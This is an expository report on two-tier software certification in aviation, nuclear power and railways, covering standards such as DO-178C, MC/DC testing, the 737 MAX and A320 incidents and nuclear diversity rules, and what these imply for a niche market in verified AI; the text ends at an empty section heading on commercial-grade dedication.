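# Two-tier software markets in aviation, nuclear power and railways, and what they imply for verified AI

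## Software that must be certified and software that need not be

Aviation, nuclear power and the railways each depend on two tiers of software with very different rules. Software in the critical tier must meet a safety standard before use, because its failure could kill people or release radiation. The commodity tier is commercial software that companies sell and update without safety certification. The critical tier is much the smaller of the two, and they often run on equipment a few metres apart.

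A single airliner has both software that must be certified and software that need not be. Its flight-control computer uses the pilot's inputs to calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls as an example of level A, the highest of aviation's five grades, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of level A software have to link every line of code to a written requirement and test every requirement.

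Seat-back entertainment systems face much lighter requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes them as non-essential in *AMC 20-19 Passenger Service and In-Flight Entertainment (IFE) Systems* (2020). Much of its guidance concerns physical dangers: wires that passengers kick, hot surfaces, smoke, and heads hitting monitors. The installer grades the software by the worst failure it could contribute to. The grade is usually level E, the lowest, though a system that also carries the crew's announcements may need a higher one. The airline can change the content and adjust the menus itself without altering the aircraft's approved configuration.

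The tablet that replaces a pilot's paper charts and manuals is typically a consumer device. *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not require the tablet's applications to be certified as part of the aircraft's design if their failure would be a minor hazard at most. The airline must still show that the tablet does not interfere with the aircraft's radios and navigation, and it should check that a sample tablet survives a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The tablet may never replace installed equipment that the airworthiness rules require. The FAA classifies the tablet by its use, so it counts as an "electronic flight bag" when it shows an aeronautical chart but not when it shows the pilot's email.

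A nuclear plant also uses both kinds of software. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when conditions leave their safe range. The software in that system performs what the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, calls category A functions, and the final draft of IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026) sets requirements for each stage of producing it. A separate standard covers software that performs only the less important category B and C functions. Neither standard covers the plant's payroll program, because it doesn't control anything that matters to safety.

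On a railway, the interlocking is the signalling logic that prevents anyone from setting conflicting train routes. If it fails, two trains can meet on one track, whereas a carriage display that shows the wrong next stop only annoys passengers. The European standard for railway software, *Railway Applications* (2023) from the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), covers both programs because it applies to signalling and to equipment on board trains. For functions unrelated to safety, though, it requires only a software quality assurance process, which can follow a general guideline from outside the railways.

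### Basic terms

A system is certified when a regulator or independent assessor accepts, based on evidence, that it is safe enough to operate. The computer scientist John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes certification as scrutiny of an argument in which evidence has to justify the applicant's claim that the system is safe. In aviation, the FAA approves a type of airliner together with its flight-control software, rather than approving the software on its own.

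Hazard analysis comes before that, and lists what can go wrong, how badly and how often. Rushby's example is a fire in the cargo hold. The designers add an automatic system to detect and suppress fires. They must then ask how that system might fail and what new hazards it introduces, so they repeat the analysis.

The hazard analysis sets the assurance level, which determines how much evidence the software needs. Aviation's levels run from A down to E. A maintenance data recorder, for instance, is level D because its failure would have only a minor effect on the flight. Railways use safety integrity levels from 4 down to 1, with a grade called Basic Integrity below that.

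A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do, and engineers check the system against it. The specification of a railway interlocking, for example, might include the rule that it never shows green signals for two crossing routes at the same time.

Testing means running the software under controlled conditions and comparing its behaviour with the specification. A tester might request two crossing routes and check that the interlocking rejects the second. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program or a model of it meets its specification. A proof for the interlocking would show that no sequence of requests can produce two green signals on crossing routes.

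Testing and proof differ in how many cases they cover. Suppose a railway interlocking has 100 inputs, each either on or off. There are 2^100 combinations, or roughly 10^30, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about forty trillion years to try them all. A tester can therefore check only a sample. A proof covers every case because it is derived from the program's structure instead of from running it.

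A proof cannot correct an error in the specification. If nobody noticed that two routes cross at a junction, and the specification omits the crossing, the proof will still succeed and trains can still collide. CENELEC warned in 2023 that there was no known way to prove a reasonably complex safety-related program free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. Better proof tools help much more with errors in the code than with hazards missing from the specification.

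CENELEC uses "verification" for any confirmation, through objective evidence, that software fulfils its requirements, including by tests and reviews. A railway engineer can therefore correctly call a component verified even if nobody has formally proved anything about it. "Verified AI" has a stricter meaning, closer to formal verification.

### What makes a market two-tier

A software market has two tiers when it meets four conditions:

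1. A rule sorts software by the consequences of its failure.
2. A cost gap follows, because software above the line needs far more evidence than software below it.
3. Few products or methods cross from one tier to the other.
4. Something keeps the tiers apart, so that trouble in the commodity tier does not spread to the critical one.

Whether software must be certified depends first on what it does on the aircraft, in the plant or on the track. Who wrote it and how good it is matter only after that. The same model of tablet can therefore be acceptable for charts but not as a substitute for a required cockpit instrument.

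The cost gap between the tiers and the scarcity of products that cross between them are connected, and the railway standard suggests how. CENELEC defines commercial off-the-shelf software as software that meets a market need and that a broad range of commercial users have found fit for purpose. In the commodity tier, then, customers' satisfaction is the evidence. An assessor in the critical tier wants records of how the developers specified, built and checked the product, and a company that never expected to need such records may not have kept them. CENELEC does let railway suppliers use existing software if it meets extra requirements. EASA has the same difficulty with hardware for entertainment systems. It concedes that commercial equipment comes from a market with different industry standards, that its parts and versions are hard to trace, and that most of the aviation tests are burdensome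 to perform on it.

Separation can be enforced by engineering or by law. EASA wants the entertainment system to draw power from a supply that feeds nothing necessary for safe flight and landing, and if the screens connect to the avionics, the installer must show that no malfunction can pass between them. For the tablet, much of the barrier is legal. The FAA does not let an airline count it as required equipment, but nothing about the device itself stops a pilot from relying on it to fly.

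"Two tiers" is a simplification, because the standards have more than two grades. Aviation's requirements decrease gradually from level A to level D and disappear at level E, and the railways' Basic Integrity covers functions whose effect on safety is too slight for level 1. Software in these lower grades has to meet a standard even though its failure would probably kill nobody. How accurate the simplification is depends on where costs jump and how often products move between tiers, which cannot be determined from the wording of a standard.

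In a two-tier market, the demand for certified software comes from a rule, and would shrink if the rule went away. In a premium segment, buyers weigh quality against price. A company buying laptops, for example, may pay extra for a sturdier model or decide that the cheap one will do. An airline is not allowed to accept a higher risk of a crash in return for cheaper flight controls, however well informed it is, because passengers and people on the ground would share the risk.

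A two-tier market keeps uncertified software out of a short list of functions, whereas a ban would keep it out of every use. Consumer tablets, for example, are legal in the cabin and, for some purposes, in the cockpit, and their makers can sell to airlines without following aviation standards.

### The standards from 1982 to 2026

Aviation has the oldest of the three families of standards. Its central document is DO-178, from the American standards organisation RTCA. Rushby dates the first version to 1982, revision A to 1985 and revision B to 1992, although RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* puts the original in 1981. The first version had three grades, called critical, essential and non-essential. Revision A numbered its levels 1 to 3, and revision B replaced the numbers with letters. The present version, DO-178C, is dated 13 December 2011 and came with a supplement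 on formal methods. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both as an acceptable route to approval. In 2026 RTCA still listed DO-178C as current, and the FAA still listed its 2017 guidance as active.

According to Quality Digest, IEC's *Software for computers in the safety systems of nuclear power stations* (1986) was the first standard to give recommendations for software in nuclear safety systems. The United States has its own guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issued a revised guide, *Criteria for Digital Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996). The fourth revision, issued in 2023, endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

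The second edition of the international standard for nuclear software, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2006), was still on sale in June 2026. Its replacement, a joint standard with the IEEE, had reached the final-draft stage that January. The companion standard for a plant's control systems as a whole, IEC 61513, was updated in June 2026, when its third edition, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026), replaced one from 2011.

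European railways had two software standards until recently, EN 50128 of 2011 for signalling and EN 50657 of 2017 for equipment on trains. CENELEC approved a merged standard, EN 50716, in October 2023 and gave its member countries until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the old ones. An amendment already in draft is meant to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning without changing the technical requirements, according to EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body.

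Software approved under an older edition of a standard can stay in use after a new edition appears. CENELEC applies its 2023 standard mainly to new developments and major modifications, and suppliers can reuse software from the earlier regime in new projects. The FAA has a procedure for reusing code that it approved under the original DO-178, which dates from the 1980s, provided that the old grade is high enough and the code has a clean service history.

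### Verified AI and the question of a niche

Verified AI is an AI system, or the output of one, that comes with a checkable proof or a quantitative bound on unsafe behaviour. The most ambitious plan for producing it is guaranteed safe AI, the name that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave to a family of research programmes with three common parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can audit. For an AI that drove trains, the world model would include track gradients and braking distances, the specification would forbid passing a red signal, and the verifier would have to show that the driving program obeys the specification wherever the world model is accurate. If the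 model had the wrong braking distance for wet rails, the guarantee would not apply on wet rails.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft and nuclear plants face exceptionally strict certification, and argue that AI systems that become as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. They also think that AI with guarantees could remain competitive with AI without them. A more modest proposal does not assume this. Developers would build verified AI only for critical uses and leave the general market to unverified systems, much as airlines buy certified flight controls and uncertified tablets.

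This raises two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether verified AI could be commercially viable in such a niche, where rules would guarantee it customers but a far larger industry would sell cheaper, unverified AI. The second is whether the niche would make the world safer. Airlines can leave the seat-back screen uncertified because a hazard analysis has found that it can do little harm, and because engineers have isolated it from the systems that fly the aircraft. Leaving most AI unverified would be comparably safe only if someone could establish that it, too, can do little harm and is isolated from critical systems.

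## How aviation sets the evidence each piece of software needs

In aviation, the hazard analysis determines how rare each failure must be and the software's level, from A to E. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet, such as reviewing the requirements or testing every branch of the code.

### From a hazard to a software level

The hazard analysis begins with functions such as flight control, navigation and fuel management. A function can fail by stopping, by working wrongly, or by acting when it shouldn't. Rushby points out that stopping is often the least serious. If an autopilot disconnects, the pilots can fly the aircraft themselves, but an autopilot that wrongly pushes the nose down creates an emergency.

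US regulations have five categories of failure. A catastrophic failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one would cut safety margins or increase the workload so much that the crew might not manage their tasks. A major failure makes the crew's work significantly harder and may injure people, while a minor one is a nuisance the crew can easily handle. Failures in the last category have no effect on safety.

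Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole service life of every aircraft of a type. Its guidance suggests a probability of about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. Rushby derives this figure from an imaginary fleet:

- The fleet has 100 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. That makes about 10^7 flight-hours.
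- Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways. That makes 100 possible failures.
- If none of the 100 is to happen in 10^7 hours, each can have a probability of only about 1 in 10^7 × 100, or 10^-9, per hour.

European guidance derives the same number from the accident record of older aircraft, which had little software. Those aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one every 10^7 hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible failures gives 10^-9 per hour for each.

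Both derivations assume 100 possible failures, and Rushby's assumes a small fleet by today's standards. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying the same hours for 33 years would accumulate about 6 × 10^8 hours. If all 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, the fleet would suffer about 60 catastrophes. Aircraft have done much better. European regulators still describe 10^-9 as a commonly accepted aid to engineering judgement.

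The corresponding limits are 10^-7 for hazardous failures and 10^-5 for major ones. A separate rule, which applies only to catastrophic failures, is that no single fault may be able to cause one, however unlikely the fault is.

The worst failure that a program could contribute to then determines its level under DO-178C.

| Level | Worst failure | Limit per flight-hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
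|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Looser than 10^-5 | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect | None | 0 | 0 |

### Why the FAA certifies only whole aircraft and engines

The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because it has learned that many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems that look separate. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats to retract during take-off. Slats are surfaces on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed. Testing either system alone would probably not have revealed the connection.

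Suppliers can reuse some of their evidence. The maker of an operating system, for instance, can reuse its test results across aircraft projects, but it still has to show that the system is safe in each new aircraft. A mathematical proof about one program is likewise only part of the evidence about an aircraft.

The FAA does not have the staff to inspect all this evidence itself, so it delegates much of the work to designated engineering representatives, who are approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers and suppliers. Rushby acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest. The argument for this arrangement is that these engineers know their systems better than an outsider could, and that the FAA can oversee more work with their help.

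### What the objectives require

Published counts of the objectives differ slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Holloway, 2013), a NASA paper, gives 63 for level C, while *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, gives 62. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, identifies seven objectives that level B adds to level C. Level B has 69 objectives, which supports the count of 62 for level C.

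Sources differ more on how many objectives require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item is not the person who developed it. Rapita Systems gives 33 such objectives for level A, 21 for B, 8 for C and 5 for D. For level B, Holloway and Graydon list only 13 verification objectives that need independence. The five quality assurance objectives also call for independent reviewers, which brings the total to 18. Rapita may also have counted the three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, which are the same at every level, so the table subtracts three from each of its totals. The results for levels C and D match the number of quality assurance objectives at those levels, but only the subtraction supports the 30 for level A.

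At level D, developers must show that the software's main requirements agree with those of the aircraft system, and that the finished program meets the software's main requirements. Level C adds requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from, checks on the design and the source code, and tests that run every statement. Level B adds tests of both outcomes of every decision in the code, and many more independent checks.

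Level A adds only two objectives to level B. Developers must meet a stricter test criterion, explained below, and must check any machine code that has no counterpart in the source code. Level A still adds more work than two objectives would normally involve, because the stricter criterion is demanding and 12 more objectives need an independent check. The largest increase in the number of objectives is from level D to level C, which adds 36.

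An objective states what developers must achieve and usually leaves the method to them. They can propose activities other than those DO-178C describes, if the certification authority agrees. With DO-178C, RTCA published four documents that cover software tools (DO-330), model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented programming (DO-332) and formal methods (DO-333). DO-248C answers common questions about DO-178C and briefly explains its rationale.

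Many of the objectives depend on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose an aircraft must never starve an engine while a tank still holds fuel. One software requirement might be to start a pump when the level in a wing tank falls too low. A more detailed requirement would specify how to compare the fuel sensors' readings, and a programmer would write a function that does so. Testers would check the function against the detailed requirement and the whole program against the pump requirement.

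Traceability helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. If a piece of code doesn't trace to a requirement, the developers must remove it or explain why the program needs it. Sometimes a design decision creates a requirement that does not follow directly from the aircraft's needs, such as a limit on how often the pump can switch on. The developers must send such a requirement to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

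### A worked example of test coverage

Level A software must meet a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false expression in the code, and a decision combines several conditions into one result. The tests must show that changing each condition can change the result while the other conditions stay the same.

Suppose a program releases the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means the wheels are on the ground, B means the pilot has pulled the lever, and C means a mechanic has turned on a maintenance switch. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

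| A, B, C | Correct result | Purpose of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | Release | Provides a comparison for A and B |
| 0, 1, 0 | Do not release | Shows that A matters, by comparison with 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Do not release | Shows that B matters, by comparison with 1, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | Release | Shows that C matters, by comparison with 0, 1, 0 |

If the programmer forgets A and writes "B or C", the lever works even in flight. Level B requires only that the decision be true in one test and false in another. The tests 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 meet that requirement, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires a test in which only A changes. In that test the lever is pulled in the air, and the faulty program fails because it releases the reversers.

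A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with ten conditions needs at least 11, although there are 1,024 possible combinations. This makes the criterion practical but leaves up to 1,013 combinations untested, and a fault that appears in only one of them could go undetected.

Testers have to derive their tests from the requirements, but they measure MC/DC coverage on the code. Rushby infers from this that MC/DC has two purposes beyond improving the testing. It makes developers write detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones will miss some branches of the code. It also exposes code that no requirements-based test reaches, which may be there by mistake. Anyone who wants to replace MC/DC has to achieve all of this another way, which is difficult because DO-178B, the edition Rushby discusses, mostly does not state what its objectives are for.

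### Tools, and proof in place of tests

Developers use other programs to write and check their software, and those tools can have errors too. A faulty compiler, for example, could turn correct source code into dangerous machine code. Developers seldom qualify their compilers, which would mean gathering enough evidence to trust the output without checking it. This is one reason they have to test the machine code so thoroughly.

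DO-330 has five grades of tool qualification, based on the software's level and what the tool could do wrong. A tool that writes part of the airborne program could insert an error, whereas a tool that only checks the program could miss one. The requirements are stricter if developers also use a checking tool's results to skip other work. For level D software, a tool that writes code needs grade 4 and a checking tool needs only grade 5, the lowest. At grade 1, the tool's makers must test its own code to MC/DC, as if it were flight-control software.

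Formal verification depends on tools of this kind. DO-333 allows a proof to replace some tests if the analysis is sound, meaning that it can raise false alarms but never misses an error of the type it is meant to find. Under the previous standard, DO-178B, developers could use proofs but found it hard to get credit for them, because many objectives explicitly required a test.

MC/DC and other measures of code coverage make little sense for a proof, which does not run the program. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four checks that take their place:

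- Engineers confirm that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can send.
- They check that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- They look for unintended connections between the program's inputs and outputs.
- They search for code that corresponds to no requirement. A person has to do at least part of this search, because DO-333 does not accept formal analysis for it.

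Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes each detailed requirement as a mathematical statement about a function's inputs and outputs. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a proof tool tries to show that the code satisfies the statement for every input. Engineers then check that the compiler has preserved this property in the machine code. They still test how the parts work together, partly because the higher-level requirements are in ordinary language.

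Moy and Ledinot report that the proofs take less effort overall than the tests they replaced, especially because engineers can run them again after a change. Airbus began moving formal methods from research to its development teams in 2001, a decade before DO-333, and had to agree with the authorities on using proofs as an alternative method.

Dassault, which makes Falcon business jets, has experimented since 2004 with proofs that its flight-control software can withstand abnormal inputs. A typical unit has about 50,000 lines of code and a few hundred properties to prove. One automatic technique, which calculates the range of values each variable can take, proves about 85% of these properties, and theorem provers handle the rest.

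An expert needs about a month to set up the analysis, which is about as long as engineers previously took to check the properties by hand for each release. The analysis therefore saves no time on the first release, but saves about a month's work on each later one. Dassault's trial is weaker evidence than Airbus's that proof can replace tests, because Dassault had never used tests for this purpose. Airbus and Dassault employees were among the article's five authors, so the companies were partly assessing their own projects.

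### How evidence of correctness becomes a failure rate

Aviation limits the probability of failure, but DO-178C's objectives concern the correctness of software. A level A program has to meet nine more objectives than a level C program, and many of its objectives require more independent checking. It is not obvious why this should make its failures 10,000 times rarer. Nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing before the aircraft enters service, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

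According to Holloway and Graydon, part of the reasoning is that safety engineers, working outside DO-178C, try to put everything needed for safety into the system's requirements. If they succeed, a program that meets its requirements is also safe. This explains why correctness matters, but not how the number of objectives relates to a failure rate. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that the standard needed almost all of its objectives. Its members agreed much less about the reasons for them, and least of all about why each objective belonged to a particular level.

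Rushby, drawing on earlier research, proposes that the objectives provide evidence that the software may be perfect. Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an expert can judge how probable it is, and the judgement should become more favourable as the evidence improves. The probability of failure then has an upper limit:

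P(fail) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fail given imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so the formula only multiplies the chance that a program is imperfect by the chance that it fails on a given occasion if it is. If those chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000.

Nuclear and aviation regulators concentrate on different halves of the formula. Nuclear protection software has to act when the reactor needs to shut down. Regulators assume it is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) to 1, and developers typically run enough random tests to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Rushby suggests that developers could test less if regulators gave them credit for careful development. If regulators accepted that P(imperfect) was below 1 in 10, tests would only have to show that the software failed less than once in 100 demands.

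Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets P(fail given imperfect) to 1. All the assurance then has to come from P(imperfect), so the chance that level A software contains a dangerous flaw would have to be about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that DO-178B, the edition he was assessing, achieves this. He knew of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. That software had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he estimated that recent software failed perhaps 10^-7 times per hour, or worse.

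He also thought that DO-178B was probably not the only reason for that rate. Manufacturers test complete systems and aircraft extensively, beyond the testing that counts toward the standard, and he thought it plausible that this reduces P(fail given imperfect) to below 10^-3. Level A development would then only need to reduce P(imperfect) to about 10^-4 to explain the record, because 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7.

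These numbers are rough. This form of the formula gives the probability of failure on one demand, whereas aviation measures failures per hour, and Rushby says he is leaving out steps. The probability of perfection also has to be judged, because no one can measure it directly. His estimate still casts serious doubt on whether compliance with level A is enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

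A proof about the code reduces P(imperfect) by ruling out coding errors, but it does not reduce the risk that the program is imperfect because its requirements are wrong.

### The safety record

In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least among airlines operating to North American or western European standards. In 2013 Holloway made a similar statement about fatal airline accidents. Software had also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once came from disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and computerised terrain warnings had largely eliminated such accidents.

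Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and made the claim untenable. Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) notes that the blame fell on poorly designed flight-control software. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

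Boeing's hazard analysis had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and promptly counteract it with the ordinary controls. Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor fault that could cause one. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

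Classifying the function as "major" also allowed it to depend on one sensor, because the rule that no single fault may cause a disaster applies only to catastrophic failures. Better compliance with DO-178C would not have solved this, because developers using the standard take the software level and the system's requirements from the safety engineers. Holloway and Graydon warn that developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement requirements that would lead the aircraft into danger.

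The MCAS code did what its requirements specified, so the crashes do not contradict Moy and Ledinot's 2013 claim that software failing to implement its requirements had killed no one since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Rushby had likewise concluded, from incident reports and anecdotal evidence, that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. So the record supports DO-178C's methods for finding coding errors much more strongly than it supports the hazard analysis. If verified AI followed the same pattern, most of the remaining danger would come from the world model and the safety specification.

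In November 2025, a problem with the Airbus A320 family led to one of the largest recalls in aviation. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the NTSB's records. Suspicion fell on one of the computers that move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose.

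On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness was in a software version called L104, running on one model of flight-control computer. EASA warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) reports that airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight with passengers. The required software was an earlier version, L103+. Airbus did not say how many aircraft this involved, but The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who put the number at some 6,000, more than half the global fleet. Most of the work took only days, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major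 Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

The cause is less certain than Airbus's announcement suggests. There was no solar proton storm in late October, and *Single event upset*, a page from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that most experts thought a cosmic ray was more likely. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. The investigation was still open, and the NTSB's record describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor.

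Engineers have long known about flipped bits, and can protect critical data by storing it three times or adding codes that reveal errors. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* guessed that L104 had a new function whose data lacked such protection. If so, the flaw could be a missing requirement or a failure to implement an existing one, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against the view that requirements are the main problem. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update to protect against loss of control in flight, so even a change made for safety can add a hazard to software already in service.

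DO-178C may not be the only reason for the good parts of the record. Rushby points out that investigators examine every accident and incident, designs change slowly, the few companies that build aircraft systems have long experience, and manufacturers have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. He worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening some of these advantages, as companies without a safety culture took on more of the programming. A new industry could adopt all of aviation's objectives and still lack the conditions that helped make them work.

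## How nuclear rules admit or exclude commercial digital equipment

A nuclear plant can buy an indicator or a controller from a company that sells mainly to refineries and drug factories. In the United States, the plant may rely on that product for safety only after someone has established that it is as dependable as one made under nuclear quality rules. This procedure, called commercial-grade dedication, lets products move from the commodity tier into the critical tier, but it works much better for a simple meter than for a complicated computer.

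### Safety-related and other equipment

US rules classify a nuclear plant's equipment as safety-related or non-safety-related. Equipment is safety-related if the plant depends on it, during and after the accidents considered in its design, to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down, or limit the release of radiation. The reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency cooling are safety-related. Controls for the turbine and the feedwater, which the plant boils into steam, generally are not, although the plant can't make electricity without them.

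The international standard IEC 61226 grades functions more finely. Category A functions have the main role in preventing an accident from causing serious harm, category B functions support them, and category C functions contribute less directly. Britain combines these categories with three classes of system. As Guerra, Hinde and Phillips (2022) explain in *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components*, the reliability a British plant claims for a device determines how thoroughly it must be checked.

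The American label is coarser, since it covers both the computers that shut down the reactor and the chillers that cool safety equipment. But the regulations let quality controls vary with a component's importance, and the industry calls the most important systems "high safety-significant".

Safety-related equipment must come from a supplier whose quality assurance programme meets Appendix B of the NRC's licensing regulations, unless someone dedicates it. Appendix B covers design, purchasing, testing and records. Before installing a part, for example, a plant must have documents on site showing that the part meets the purchase requirements.

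Two IEEE standards contain much of the technical detail. The NRC (2023) lists IEEE 603 among its legal requirements, along with the 1971 standard that preceded it. IEEE 603 applies to safety systems of any technology and requires them to keep working after any single failure. IEEE 7-4.3.2, which the NRC endorses as guidance, adds criteria for computers. Its clauses cover fault detection, access control, common-cause failure and simplicity.

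The protection system must also be separate from the plant's control systems. If part of a control system fails, even a part that the two systems share, the rest of the protection system must still meet all its requirements. A feedwater controller can therefore crash without preventing a shutdown. Separation also makes it harder for an intruder on the plant's ordinary networks to reach the protection system.

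### Why four channels can fail together

A reactor trip system, the part of the protection system that shuts down the reactor, often has four channels, each with its own sensors, power supply and computer. Suppose each computer votes for a shutdown when the pressure exceeds a limit, and two votes are enough. A single false vote then cannot shut the reactor down. If one channel is out for maintenance and another fails, the remaining two can still shut it down.

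This works well if the channels fail independently. Suppose each fails to respond to one demand in 1,000, so that p = 10^-3. The system fails only if at least three channels fail on the same demand:

P(system fails) = 4p^3(1 − p) + p^4 ≈ 4 × 10^-9

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a bug in a program that all four channels run. All four computers receive similar readings, reach the faulty instruction and fail to vote. The probability of this is 0.01 × 10^-3, or 10^-5, about 2,500 times the previous result, and adding a fifth channel with the same program would not reduce it.

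A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several redundant devices at once. Redundancy protects against hardware faults because parts usually wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, as the *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) points out, so a software fault is a design error that has been in every copy from the start. The guideline comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities fund. It calls common-cause failure from software errors the most notable concern about digital safety equipment.

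### The diversity requirement and its relaxation

The NRC's traditional remedy is diversity, which means having a second way to perform the function that is unlikely to share the first one's faults. The agency's commissioners set the policy in 1993, and its staff apply it through a review guide called Branch Technical Position 7-19. The applicant proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It assumes that a software fault disables the same function in every channel.
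2. It goes through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis and works out, using realistic assumptions, whether other equipment would keep the consequences acceptable.
3. Where nothing else would, it adds a diverse means of protection. This can be equipment that is not safety-related, if its quality is good enough.
4. It gives the operators displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers.

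The backup for the four-channel system might be electronic circuits with no software. If the backup fails on one demand in 100 and its failures are independent of the bug, the probability of total failure drops from 10^-5 to 10^-7. But the plant has to buy, connect, test and maintain a second system, and the applicant has to reanalyse the accidents with the first system disabled.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, thinks the drawbacks of diverse systems often outweigh the benefits. Its draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) argues that they make a plant more complex and more expensive to run, take resources from more important safety work, and leave some causes of common failure untouched, such as wrong requirements. If two teams write different programs from a specification with the wrong pressure limit, both programs will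 respond at the wrong pressure, though a backup that measures something else, such as temperature, may still work. Rushby's finding that flight software failed mainly because of its requirements suggests that this limitation of diverse programs is serious.

In 2023 the NRC's commissioners relaxed the policy to let applicants use risk estimates to justify alternatives to a diverse backup for dealing with a common-cause failure. NEI's draft proposes a method for this. Engineers look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as a missing shutdown command, and pick out those that could occur in several redundant channels and contribute to reactor core damage. They set a target for reducing each risk, trace the possible causes, and choose measures to prevent or mitigate them. They present the results in a structured argument that the plant has dealt with each credible cause.

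NEI supports its case for risk-based regulation with a tenfold fall between 1992 and 2020 in the average core damage frequency of US plants, which is the estimated frequency of accidents that damage the fuel. The fall is some evidence that plants can use risk estimates well. But many plants still had analogue protection systems during those years, so it is weak evidence about whether digital protection would be safe without a diverse backup. The risk-based method also depends on engineers finding the relevant causes, whereas a good backup can protect against a bug that nobody thought of.

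### How commercial-grade dedication works

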